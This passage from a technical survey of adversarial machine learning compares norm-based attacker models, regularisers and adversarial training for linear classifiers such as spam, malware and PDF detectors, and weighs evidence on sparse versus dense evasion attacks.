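The proof is short. Moving an input by a distance d lowers its margin by at most d‖w‖*, and the hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of margin lost, so the whole budget c can add at most c‖w‖* to the total loss. The attacker can add exactly that much by using the whole budget on one input that the classifier already gets wrong, because that input's loss rises with every further step. Non-separable data contain such an input whatever the weights.

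If the data are separable, the equality can fail. Suppose every training input has a margin of at least 5 under the weights (4, 3, 0) and the attacker has a total ℓ2 budget of 0.5. No margin can fall below 2.5, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero, but the penalty still adds 2.5. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The standard SVM penalises the squared length of w instead of the length, but this only changes the constant in front of the penalty. Training a standard SVM on non-separable data is therefore equivalent to training against an ℓ2 attacker with some total budget, which the user usually hasn't chosen.

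Xu and colleagues also use the result to explain why regularised SVMs work well on new data when there is no attacker. They treat new inputs as disturbed copies of the training inputs. As both sets grow, the share of new inputs that can be paired with a nearby training input of the same class approaches 100%, and the norm penalty accounts for the small differences between the inputs in each pair.

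### A budget for each input

In adversarial training, every input has its own budget. The next table compares the two kinds of budget for three inputs, with weights (4, 3, 0) and an ℓ2 attack.

| Margin before attack | Hinge loss before attack | Shared budget of 0.5 | Budget of 0.5 for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

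The shared budget adds 2.5 to the total loss, exactly c‖w‖*. The individual budgets add 5, whereas a shared budget equal to their sum, 1.5, would have added 7.5. The individual budgets add less because the attacker can't transfer the first input's budget, which is useless there, to the other inputs. With individual budgets, the attack on each input adds between zero and ε‖w‖* to the loss, depending on the input's margin, so no fixed penalty on the weights reproduces the problem exactly.

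Xu and colleagues consider individual budgets too conservative, since they allow the worst disturbance to hit every input at once. This objection is fair for random noise but weaker for spam, where the sender disguises every message and can't change one message more by leaving another alone. The individual budget therefore matches a dense feature attack more closely.

The difference is clearest on data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies this case for gradient descent on the logistic loss with an ℓ∞ budget. The weights grow without limit on such data, so only their direction matters. Ordinary training approaches the direction with the largest margin on the original data, while adversarial training approaches the one with the largest worst-case margin.

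One of their examples has two inputs of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with ε = 0.25 and no bias. Ordinary training gives a weight direction of about (0.89, 0.45), and adversarial training gives (1, 0). Adversarial training drops the second feature because the attacker can reduce it to zero in the first input. With weights of length 1, this raises the smallest margin under attack from 0.22 to 0.25 and lowers the smallest margin without an attack from 0.56 to 0.5.

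Convergence is very slow. In this example, the distance from the robust direction after t steps shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t, a ratio that is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Feng and Paudice also prove that, even though the problem is convex, for any ε and any number of steps there is a dataset on which the simplest training method leaves the loss above its minimum by an amount that depends only on ε.

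### Matching the penalty to the attack

Demontis and colleagues conclude from Xu and colleagues' theorem that a classifier's designer should penalise the norm of the weights that is dual to the norm used to measure the attack.

- Against an ℓ2 attack, use an ℓ2 penalty, as in the standard SVM.
- Against an ℓ∞ attack, use an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero.
- Against an ℓ1 attack, use an ℓ∞ penalty, which tends to make the weights equal in size.

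To see why, take the input (1, 0.5) and three classifiers without a bias term that all give it a score of 2. The table shows how far one unit of attack lowers each classifier's score.

| Weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 1.79 | 1.6 |
| (1.33, 1.33) | 2.67 | 1.89 | 1.33 |

The classifier that uses only one feature does best against the ℓ∞ attack, which changes every feature that the classifier uses. Each additional feature gives the attacker another place to do damage, and here the second feature contributes too little evidence to make up for it. The ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget into the feature with the largest weight, so equal weights are the best defence. A sparse classifier is therefore the match for an attack that changes many features, and a classifier with evenly spread weights is the match for an attack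 that changes few. (Whether an ℓ1 penalty is as poor a choice against real sparse attacks as this suggests is disputed.)

The rule also applies when some features are harder to change than others. Suppose the size of an attack is √(4δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²), where the factor of 4 means that the first feature is harder to change. The dual norm divides each squared weight by the corresponding factor, so for w = (4, 3, 0) it is √(16/4 + 9) ≈ 3.6, down from 5. The designer can therefore use larger weights on features that are harder to change.

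Adversarial training already includes the dual norm in its loss, so it isn't obvious that adding the same norm as a separate penalty helps. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated the effect for Gaussian data with very many features and training inputs. Against ℓ∞ attacks, an additional ℓ1 penalty beat an ℓ2 penalty when training data were scarce and ε was large. With no attack, they expected ℓ2 to be better. Between these extremes, the best exponent r in a penalty of the form Σ|wⱼ|^r fell smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε grew.

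They also give a more general reason for the rule. A classifier under attack usually has a higher error on new inputs than on its training inputs. Their bound on this gap has two parts. The first would be there without an attacker, and the second is proportional to ε times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows, divided by the square root of the number of training inputs. Keeping the dual norm small limits the second part. The bound may be loose, but it holds for any distribution of the data.

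### Moving a distribution

Shared and individual budgets are both special cases of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within a given distance of the training data. This distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In the version of order p, the average of dᵖ may be at most εᵖ, where d is the distance an input moves. For p = 1, each move counts towards this limit in proportion to its distance, as in the 2014 definition of a dense feature attack.

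Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, start from a general identity for the worst-case average loss, which equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

λεᵖ + averageᵢ max over x′ of [loss(x′) − λ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ᵖ]

The expression in brackets is the payoff of an attacker who is penalised for each change, with λ as the weight on the penalty. DRO therefore connects the budget with the penalties in the earlier games.

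With p = 1 and the hinge loss, the minimum is easy to find. The attacker again faces a proportional penalty, so the worst case is infinite if λ is below ‖w‖*, and otherwise moving an input never pays. The lowest admissible price is therefore λ = ‖w‖*, and the worst-case average loss is

ε‖w‖* + average hinge loss

This is Xu and colleagues' penalty divided by the number of inputs. It no longer requires non-separable data, because the attacker here can move a tiny share of the probability very far, whereas theirs has to move whole inputs.

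At the other extreme, when p = ∞, no part of the data may move further than ε, so each example has its own budget, as in adversarial training.

Stefansson and colleagues study the cases in between for linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. They show that the opponent can give each input its own budget tᵢ, provided that the average of tᵢᵖ is at most εᵖ. The attack then increases the absolute error on input i from |rᵢ| to |rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*. For example, take two inputs with errors of 1 and 3, and let ε‖w‖* = 1. With p = ∞, the errors grow to 2 and 4, and the average squared error doubles from 5 to 10. With p = 2, the opponent gives the input with the larger error three times the budget of the other, the errors grow to about 1.45 and 4.34, and the average squared error rises to about 10.5. If p is below 2, the worst case is infinite because the squared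 loss grows faster than the transport cost.

### Where adversarial training differs from ridge and lasso

Regression makes it easier to compare adversarial training with the two most common regularisers. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² to the average squared error, and the lasso adds λ‖w‖₁. For adversarial training with individual budgets, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use the formula

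average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖*)²

Expanding the square gives

average rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖*·(average |rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖*²

The middle term penalises the norm in proportion to the model's average error, so the penalty weakens as the fit improves. Ridge and lasso instead use a fixed λ.

On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso produced almost identical coefficients across the range of penalties. They also showed that the two solutions approximately agree when the features are symmetrically distributed around zero.

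The methods differ most when the penalty is small or large. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a single training input of Euclidean length 1 and a target value of 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, a prediction of a has a worst-case error of |1 − a| + ε|a|. For ε below 1, the best prediction is exactly 1, and for ε above 1 it is 0. Ridge regression predicts 1/(1 + λ), which declines smoothly as λ grows.

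| λ or ε | Ridge prediction | Adversarial prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model has more features than training inputs. For every ε up to a threshold, the best solution to adversarial training is the perfect fit to the training data, noise included, that has the smallest dual norm. Ridge and lasso reach such a fit only as λ approaches zero. Adversarial training with a small attack budget therefore doesn't prevent a large model from memorising its training data.

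With the adaptive penalty, the designer does not need to know how noisy the data are. To guarantee a small prediction error, the lasso's λ has to be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which is usually unknown. The corresponding ε in ℓ∞ adversarial training doesn't depend on it, because the average error in the middle term already grows with the noise. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the same is true for every order p from 2 to ∞. With ε set this way, the prediction error on the training inputs falls at least as fast as 1/√n for n inputs. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it falls as fast as 1/n if few features matter and the features satisfy a condition that strong correlations can violate.

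For ℓ2 attacks the link with ridge regression is even closer. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses training that uses each randomly drawn Gaussian input once. The error evolves, up to constant factors, as in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty that both change during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression whose λ is determined by the training rather than set in advance. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends this line of work from linear models to kernel methods, which can fit non-linear functions.

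### Attacks that leave the true class unchanged

The worst-case formula assumes that an input keeps its label however the attacker changes it. But a large enough edit can turn a spam message into a harmless one, which a filter should let through. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate classification errors from true label changes by assuming that a second linear classifier gives the true labels. They call an attack consistent if it makes the trained classifier mislabel the input but leaves the second classifier's score unchanged.

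Under an ℓ2 budget, a consistent attack can use only the part of w perpendicular to the true weights. Suppose the true classifier depends only on the first feature, and the trained one has weights (4, 3, 0). The perpendicular part is (0, 3, 0), so a consistent attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by 1.5, compared with 2.5 for an unrestricted attack. If the trained weights had the same length but pointed in exactly the true direction, no consistent attack would exist, though the standard formula would still subtract 2.5.

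Keeping the true score constant is stricter than keeping the label, since a spammer can tone down a sales pitch and still send spam. The damage from label-preserving attacks therefore lies between the figures for consistent and unrestricted attacks.

More training data helps against both kinds of attack, and the error under consistent attacks falls faster. In the Gaussian model of Vilucchio and colleagues, however, a classifier trained on finite data never learns the true direction exactly, so some consistent attacks always remain, and they can be small. For inputs of length about 1 with d features, an ℓ2 attack of size about 1/√d is enough to flip half of the labels. With 10,000 features, that is about 1% of the input's length.

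### Choosing the budget and the norm

The designer has to choose ε without knowing what the attacker will do. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, which indicates the size of the disturbance and the best norm. But this measures how much inputs vary naturally, and a spammer may change them much more. The method of choosing ε without knowing the noise has the same limitation, since it is designed for accurate prediction on unattacked data. Even when the size of the attack is known, setting ε to that size in training is not always best. Ribeiro and colleagues sometimes got better results under attack with a different value.

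Penalising the wrong norm can make the defence almost useless. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for the earlier classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 as for one with a single weight of 1, but an ℓ∞ attack lowers the first classifier's margin 100 times as much. This ratio is the square root of the number of features. The same factor appears in Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on how much ℓ∞ attacks can harm a regression model that fits its training data with the smallest possible ℓ2 norm.

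Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on untouched inputs, because it discards features that the attacker can erase, even though they may be very informative when there is no attack. Feng and Paudice give an example with two inputs. This loss of accuracy grows with ε. In the regression problem, once the budget exceeds a finite threshold, the best worst-case model has all its weights equal to zero and makes the same prediction for every input.

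## Whether a real attacker can and would change every feature

The defences described so far prepare for an attacker who can change any feature. The 2014 objection in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* has two premises and a conclusion:

- The attacker wants the altered input to keep doing its job, so spam must still look like spam to the person who reads it.
- Changing many features stops the input from doing its job.
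- A rational attacker therefore changes few features.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. An attacker has to lower the score by a certain amount, so changing fewer features means changing each one more. With weights (4, 3, 0) and a score of 10, the attacker can bring the score to zero by lowering the first feature by 2.5 or the first two by about 1.43 each. The argument holds only if the single large change does less harm than the two smaller ones. Binary features don't have this problem, because every change to them is the same size.

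Yin and colleagues put the argument more cautiously in 2018. They asked only that spam "remain effective", and wrote that a sparse attack "could potentially" achieve this.

### Which changes spoil an input?

Attackers want their inputs to keep working, but what counts as working depends on the attacker. Kireev and colleagues count an attack as a threat if the fraudster can make the changes, can afford them and gets the money. They don't require the disguised transaction to resemble the original, or even to keep its true class.

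The claim that many changes spoil the input is much weaker. For images it is close to the reverse of the truth, as Demontis and colleagues' comparison of blur with salt-and-pepper noise suggests. For malware, the number of changes is a poor guide to whether the file still works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that a program still works with many do-nothing instructions inserted, but removing a single JavaScript tag may disable a malicious file.

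Spam fits the claim better, and Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers typically changed few words. But whether a message stays intact depends on which changes the spammer makes, not how many. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, notes that arbitrary word changes usually alter a text's meaning even when there are few of them. Deleting the product's name ruins an advertisement, while adding thirty irrelevant words below the signature may not.

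Credit scoring, which the 2014 paper lists among its applications, is somewhere in between. If an applicant has to pay for every improvement, changing more features costs more, and the cost functions of Kireev and colleagues allow for this. But paying off a small debt is easier than doubling a salary, so an applicant might sensibly change five easy features and leave one hard feature alone.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, provide the best evidence that the number of changed features is a poor measure of effort. They attacked DREBIN, a linear SVM that detects Android malware from binary features such as the permissions an app requests, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version whose more evenly spread weights force an attacker to change more features. Their simulated attacker added working code from harmless apps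 to malicious ones. This let every malicious app that the detectors had caught pass as harmless, except those on which their software crashed.

Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading the other detector, but the overall statistics of the finished apps were much the same for both, and most apps stayed within the normal range for harmless ones. The code changes usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with a norm overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM.

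### Feature space and problem space

An attacker edits an object z, such as an email or app, and a feature mapping φ turns it into the vector of numbers x = φ(z) that the classifier receives. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of objects the problem space and the set of feature vectors the feature space.

A dense feature attack takes place entirely in feature space. The attacker chooses a perturbation δ, and the model takes it for granted that some object has the features x + δ. For software, there is generally no way to run φ backwards and find that object. The attacker has to edit the program and see what features result, which will often be

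x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects of the edit. In the example spam filter, "free" has a weight of 0.5 and "meeting" has a weight of −1. Suppose the spammer adds a few lines of office chatter to get four occurrences of "meeting" into an email, and one line also contains "free". The intended change lowers the score by 4, and the side effect raises it by 0.5.

Side effects are a bigger problem in software, because a borrowed piece of code needs other code to work. A single edit can therefore change many features. An attack that takes few edits, and so is sparse in the problem space, may be dense in the feature space.

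Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the edits, and the edited object must keep its function and look genuine to a person who inspects it. The edits must also survive automatic processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

They also prove two theorems that connect the spaces. A successful attack in the problem space exists only if some perturbation fools the classifier while obeying the constraints on the features. Such a perturbation guarantees a real attack if the attacker can also produce every permitted change to the features. This holds for images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. It is therefore realistic to assume that an attacker can change all features at will in digital images, but not in software, though the 2014 paper discussed this assumption mainly in connection with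 spam.

### What a norm leaves out

A norm gives every perturbation a finite size, including perturbations that nobody can carry out.

Some features are fixed, and others can move in only one direction, like the keyword counts in Demontis and colleagues' PDF detector. A norm assigns the same size to an increase and an equal decrease, so giving a feature a larger weight can't restrict it to one direction. The cost functions of Kireev and colleagues can assign different costs to increases and decreases.

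Other features have to change together. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, ran a standard attack with a Euclidean cost against a neural network that detects malicious internet domains. The attack fooled the network 98% of the time at a distance of 20, but it produced records like this one:

| Feature | Original | After the attack | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers contacting the domain (IP addresses) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
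| Total connections | 15 | 233.56 | 233.56 |
| Average connections per computer | 15 | 59.94 | 233.56 |
| Average ratio of received to sent bytes | 8.27 | 204.01 | 204.01 |
| Highest ratio | 8.27 | 240.02 | 204.01 |
| Lowest ratio | 8.27 | 119.12 | 204.01 |

With only one computer, the average number of connections must equal the total, and the three ratios must be equal. Even the consistent version has 233.56 connections, which is impossible because connections come in whole numbers. Chernikova and Oprea's method changes related features together. In a second application, detecting traffic from hijacked computers, they could get a malicious sample past the detector by adding 12 connections. The dependencies between features ruled out many perturbations but didn't make the detector safe.

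Finally, a vector may match no real object for reasons that are hard to write down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing page. One feature records whether the page uses a function for sending email, so it can only be 0 or 1, but an attack sets it to 0.5. The same vector describes a page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. A modeller can forbid both errors, but a complete list of such rules is rarely available. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore extract rules automatically from a dataset by looking for combinations of values that hardly ever occur. In a phishing test, they could turn vectors that obeyed these rules into real web pages more often than vectors from earlier methods.

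*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that an attack designed for images greatly changed the distribution of a categorical feature when applied without constraints to tabular data. A constrained version preserved the logic of the data and took only slightly longer to run.

Sheatsley and colleagues found that attacks under automatically learned constraints often failed, and argued that classifiers are safer in practice than feature-space attacks suggest. Those failures were at least partly due to a weaker attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same type of constraints with a better attack and raised the success rate from at most 60% to 87.6%.

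### Swapping one word for another

A norm can also overstate how hard a change is for an attacker. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, study feature cross-substitution, in which spammers replace a word with a synonym or a misspelling. Replacing "prize" with "award" preserves the message's meaning but changes two binary features, so a uniform linear cost function assigns it a cost of 2, the same as deleting "prize" and adding an unrelated word.

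Li and Vorobeychik correct this by assigning each feature i a class Fᵢ of acceptable substitutes. The cost becomes

Σᵢ aᵢ · min |x′ⱼ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the altered message, and aᵢ is the importance of feature i. The minimum runs over the features j in Fᵢ that the spammer has changed. If "prize" and "award" are in the same class, swapping them costs nothing, because the 1 that disappeared from one feature turns up in the other. Deleting "prize" without a replacement still costs 1 if its importance is 1.

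In simulations on the Enron email collection, attacks had much lower costs under this cost function than under the linear one, and the difference grew with the size of the classes. A spammer with a limited budget can therefore evade the filter far more often than the linear cost predicts.

Cross-substitution also changes which features the attacker uses. Under a norm cost, the attacker has no reason to change a feature with zero weight. A spammer looking for a synonym wants one, because it can keep the deleted word's meaning without affecting the score.

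This gives the designer a reason to be careful about dropping features. Li and Vorobeychik tested four types of classifier on Enron mail, with 3,172 training emails and 2,000 test emails in each round, half of them spam. They ranked words by how differently they occurred in spam and legitimate mail, and trained each classifier on between 5 and 1,000 of the top words. Without an attack, error was usually lowest with a moderate number of words. When simulated spammers responded to the filter, the best number of words tended to be higher under both the linear cost and the new one, but substitution could make the increase in error larger. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion accounted for most of the error.

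A simple remedy is to replace each class of interchangeable words with one feature that records whether any of them occurs. Swapping "prize" for "award" then leaves the feature unchanged. This remedy often worked better than Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg methods on the Enron mail, but it did relatively poorly on another spam collection.

Li and Vorobeychik's more elaborate method trains a linear classifier against simulated spammers who search for low-cost disguises. It did better than the alternatives on all three of their datasets. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the simulated spammers in the test searched in much the same way as those in training. As they allowed the spammers to send more test messages, the trained classifiers used more features. (Their training objective includes an ℓ1 regulariser, which on its own favours using fewer.)

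### Whose costs are these?

Vorobeychik writes that norm costs remain the most common choice in work on detecting spam, malware and intrusions, even though researchers widely understand that these costs miss attackers' real constraints. Early security papers tended to use the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, while papers on images use ℓ2 or ℓ∞, a difference he attributes mainly to research conventions. In strategic classification, the usual costs are linear or separable, and he thinks the main reason is mathematical convenience.

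Work on tabular data is no more consistent. Ben-Tov and colleagues compare eight earlier works on attacks. Four count the changed features, two weight the changes by feature importance, one uses the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and one, by Kireev and colleagues, measures cost in money.

Ben-Tov and colleagues object to both common ways of limiting an attacker's changes. A limit on the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm may let the attacker change many features, and a limit on the number of changed features may allow very large changes to a few. Their own measure combines the number of changed features with the largest single change, after putting the features on a common scale. Their attack changed relatively few features, and by smaller amounts than earlier attacks did.

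This compromise is easy to apply to a new dataset, but a common scale doesn't reflect how hard each feature is to change. Two features that vary equally in the data may differ a thousandfold in difficulty. Kireev and colleagues' approach can capture that difference, but someone has to assign each feature's difficulty by hand.

### Training against the wrong attacker

A designer may reply that the attacker model doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. The designer could cite the point by Kireev and colleagues that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough. If the model never overstates the cost of a change, the formula g(x)/‖w‖* gives a guaranteed minimum cost for evading a linear classifier.

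Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) apply this in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*. They represent the possible inputs as points in a graph, connected by feasible edits that each have a cost, and search for the lowest-cost path to an input that fools the classifier. They think norms generally describe such attackers' costs poorly. But where a norm does give the cost of each edit, the size of the smallest unrestricted attack is a lower bound on the remaining cost, and the search can use this bound to avoid exploring most of the graph.

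The guarantee fails if the model overstates the cost of a change. The spam email in the first section contained "prize" four times and scored 4, with a weight of 1 on that word. Under a uniform linear cost, evading the filter costs at least 4. But a spammer can replace all four occurrences with a synonym that the filter ignores, which lowers the score to zero and keeps the pitch intact. The dense attacker is too strong because it can change any feature, but also too weak because its cost function penalizes harmless changes. Tests are therefore needed to determine whether training against this attacker helps.

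Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, report that their defence still worked when the designer's model of the attacker was wrong. Tong and colleagues tested feature-space models more severely, using attacks that alter real PDF files. Their main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file, then runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm. They used it against two detectors based on file structure, SL2013 and Hidost, and two versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata.

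To defend each detector, they repeatedly attacked it in feature space and retrained it on the results. The attacker in this model minimises the detector's score plus a multiple of the squared Euclidean distance, much like Brückner and Scheffer's sender. For comparison, they retrained detectors on files that EvadeML had altered. The next table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

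| Detector | No defence | Trained on altered files | Trained on feature-space attacks | Same, with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (6,087 binary features) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (961 binary features) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate (135 numerical features) | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFRate (135 binary features) | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |

Feature-space training made the structural detectors considerably more robust, but still much less robust than they could have been. It fully protected the numerical version of PDFRate. We can learn little about this training from the binary version, because EvadeML couldn't evade that version even without it.

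These results don't compare dense attacks with sparse ones. Three of the four detectors use binary features, for which the squared distance equals the number of changed features, so a modeller who believed in sparse attacks could have used it too. The squared distance favours many small changes only for the fourth detector, the numerical PDFRate, where the training worked best. With only one such detector, it's hard to say whether that is more than a coincidence.

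The last column shows the feature-space attack when the simulated attacker can't change conserved features. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would disable the malicious function, for example a feature that marks the presence of a script the attack needs. They found only 8 in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the binary PDFRate. Keeping these features fixed closed most or all of the gap.

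It also reduced the damage that feature-space training did to accuracy on ordinary files. This is probably because an unrestricted attacker can delete every sign of an attack from the vector, so the detector has to learn to classify such vectors as malicious, even though a file with those features may be harmless.

Ordinary feature selection doesn't find the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to reduce SL2013 to 8 features, only 3 of them were conserved, and EvadeML easily got past the resulting detector. A feature can help recognise old malware merely because attackers were careless, for example in leaving out a document's author, which they can easily fix.

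A detector that uses only the conserved features isn't a good solution either. For SL2013, it stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a setting where it wrongly blocked 4% of harmless ones.

Detectors trained on realistic attacks could still fail against a different one. Most detectors trained on EvadeML's files stopped none of the attacks from MalGAN, while those trained in feature space with conserved features stopped all of them. Tong and colleagues also built an attack that hides the conserved features of PDFRate from the software that extracts them. It always evaded the detector that used only those features, but the binary PDFRate trained with the restricted feature-space attack still caught 98% of the files. Training on a rough model of many attacks can therefore protect a detector better than training on an exact copy of one. These results cover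 only one file format and one method of retraining, and the attackers were programs written by researchers.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks in three applications. The training effectively protected a detector of hijacked computers, helped text classifiers only a little, and did not protect a malware detector. Generating more unrealistic examples didn't fix this.

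They explain the differences by how the attacks move the inputs. For hijacked computers and text, the unrealistic attacks moved inputs in similar directions to the realistic ones. In the malware test, the unrealistic attacks moved inputs in different directions and a much shorter distance. A designer could check this on a small sample of realistic attacks before relying on unrealistic ones as a substitute. The substitute can be much faster, since a realistic malware example took about 45 seconds to generate and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

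## Which regulariser resists sparse attacks

The literature contains two recommendations for a designer who expects attackers to change only a few features. *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* recommends an ℓ1 regulariser, and Yin and colleagues repeated this advice in 2018. Demontis and colleagues recommend an ℓ∞ regulariser. These recommendations conflict because an ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to zero, while an ℓ∞ penalty tends to make all weights equal in size.

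Two classifiers without bias, one with weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and the other with weights (1, 1, 1, 1), both give the input (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of 4. The table shows the attack size needed to bring that score to zero and the size of each penalty on the weights.

| | Weights (4, 0, 0, 0) | Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ1 attack | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest ℓ2 attack | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ attack | 1 | 1 |
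| ℓ1 penalty | 4 | 4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 4 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ penalty | 4 | 1 |

An attacker with an ℓ1 cost evades the first classifier by lowering one feature by one unit. Evading the second takes four units, however the attacker divides them among the features. The second classifier's even weights therefore defend better against a sparse attack, and an ℓ∞ penalty strongly favours them.

The ℓ1 penalty is the same for both classifiers. When all features are equally informative, it neither favours nor discourages concentrated weights, so a slight advantage of one feature in the training data can be enough to give that feature all the weight. By this arithmetic the ℓ1 recommendation looks wrong, and the evidence for it needs closer examination.

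### The game behind the ℓ1 recommendation

Wang (2015), in *Robust and Adversarial Data Mining*, a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2014 paper, presents the game and the experiments in detail. The designer first trains an ordinary classifier. The attacker sees its weights w and chooses one vector α to add to every spam message:

minimise over α: average over spam of ℓ(w·(xᵢ + α), −1) + λ‖α‖

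Here ℓ is the designer's loss, computed with the label for legitimate mail, so it is small when the filter lets the spam through. The designer then retrains on the shifted data with a penalty on w. The players alternate until the ℓ1 norms of the attacker's shifts sum to a preset limit. Each player's penalty can use the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm, which gives four versions of the game.

With an ℓ1 penalty, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight in each round, unless there is a tie. Retraining may then give another feature the largest weight. In one run with 50 features, the sparse attacker had changed 13 of them by the end.

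Wang illustrates the attacks with 16×16-pixel images of handwritten digits, with sevens as the malicious class and nines as the legitimate one. The sparse attack made the classifier label a seven as a nine by changing one pixel, while the dense attack changed many pixels by smaller amounts. According to a news item from UTS (2015), the Sydney university where Liu worked, the pixel was an extra dot at the centre-left of the seven. The classifier had an ℓ2 penalty, so the example doesn't show that an ℓ1 penalty would have stopped the sparse attack.

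The main experiment used the mailing-list collection from Brückner and Scheffer's tests. Wang trained classifiers on older mail and measured their F-measure on later mail. These are the results with the logistic loss:

| Designer's penalty | Attacker assumed in training | January 2000 to April 2003 | April 2003 to May 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | none | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| ℓ2 | dense (ℓ2) | 0.962 | 0.939 |
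| ℓ2 | sparse (ℓ1) | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| ℓ1 | none | 0.961 | 0.922 |
| ℓ1 | dense (ℓ2) | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| ℓ1 | sparse (ℓ1) | 0.970 | 0.955 |

The version with ℓ1 penalties for both players did best in both periods. But most of the improvement on later mail came from training against a sparse attacker, which raised the ℓ2 classifier from 0.936 to 0.953. Switching that classifier's penalty to ℓ1 added only another 0.002, which may well be chance, since Wang doesn't report how much the results vary between training samples. Without an attacker in training, the ℓ1 classifier was clearly worse than the ℓ2 classifier.

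Tests with two other losses don't settle which regulariser resists sparse attacks, because none of them includes the same game with an ℓ2 penalty for the designer. On the later mail, the game with two ℓ1 penalties scored 0.937 with the squared loss and 0.941 with the hinge loss, compared with 0.922 and 0.932 for ordinary ℓ1 classifiers. It also scored higher than Liu and Chawla's earlier game and, with the hinge loss, the free-range model of Zhou and colleagues.

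A more basic problem with the main experiment is that the simulated attack was sparse in derived features but probably dense in words. Wang first used kernel principal component analysis to replace the 266,378 original features with 50 combinations of them. Each combination depends on many word counts, so a spammer who wanted to change just one combination would generally have to change many words.

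Two further results seem to favour the sparse model of the attacker, but both are weak evidence. The sparse attack made spam and legitimate mail overlap with a smaller total change than the dense attack, but Wang measured both changes by the ℓ1 norm, which only the sparse attacker was trying to keep small. In another test, an ℓ2 classifier trained against the sparse attacker missed less spam than one trained against the dense attacker when both blocked the same share of legitimate mail. But the published curves start at a share of 40%, which is too high for a usable mail filter.

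### A theorem about dense disturbances

Wang also gives theoretical reasons for an ℓ1 penalty. One is a theorem by Xu and colleagues about linear regression. Suppose an opponent may disturb the values of feature j across the whole training set by a vector of Euclidean length at most λⱼ. The worst-case error is then

‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σⱼ λⱼ|wⱼ|

where X holds the training inputs and y the target values. If all the λⱼ are equal, the second term is an ℓ1 penalty, so the penalty protects against this opponent.

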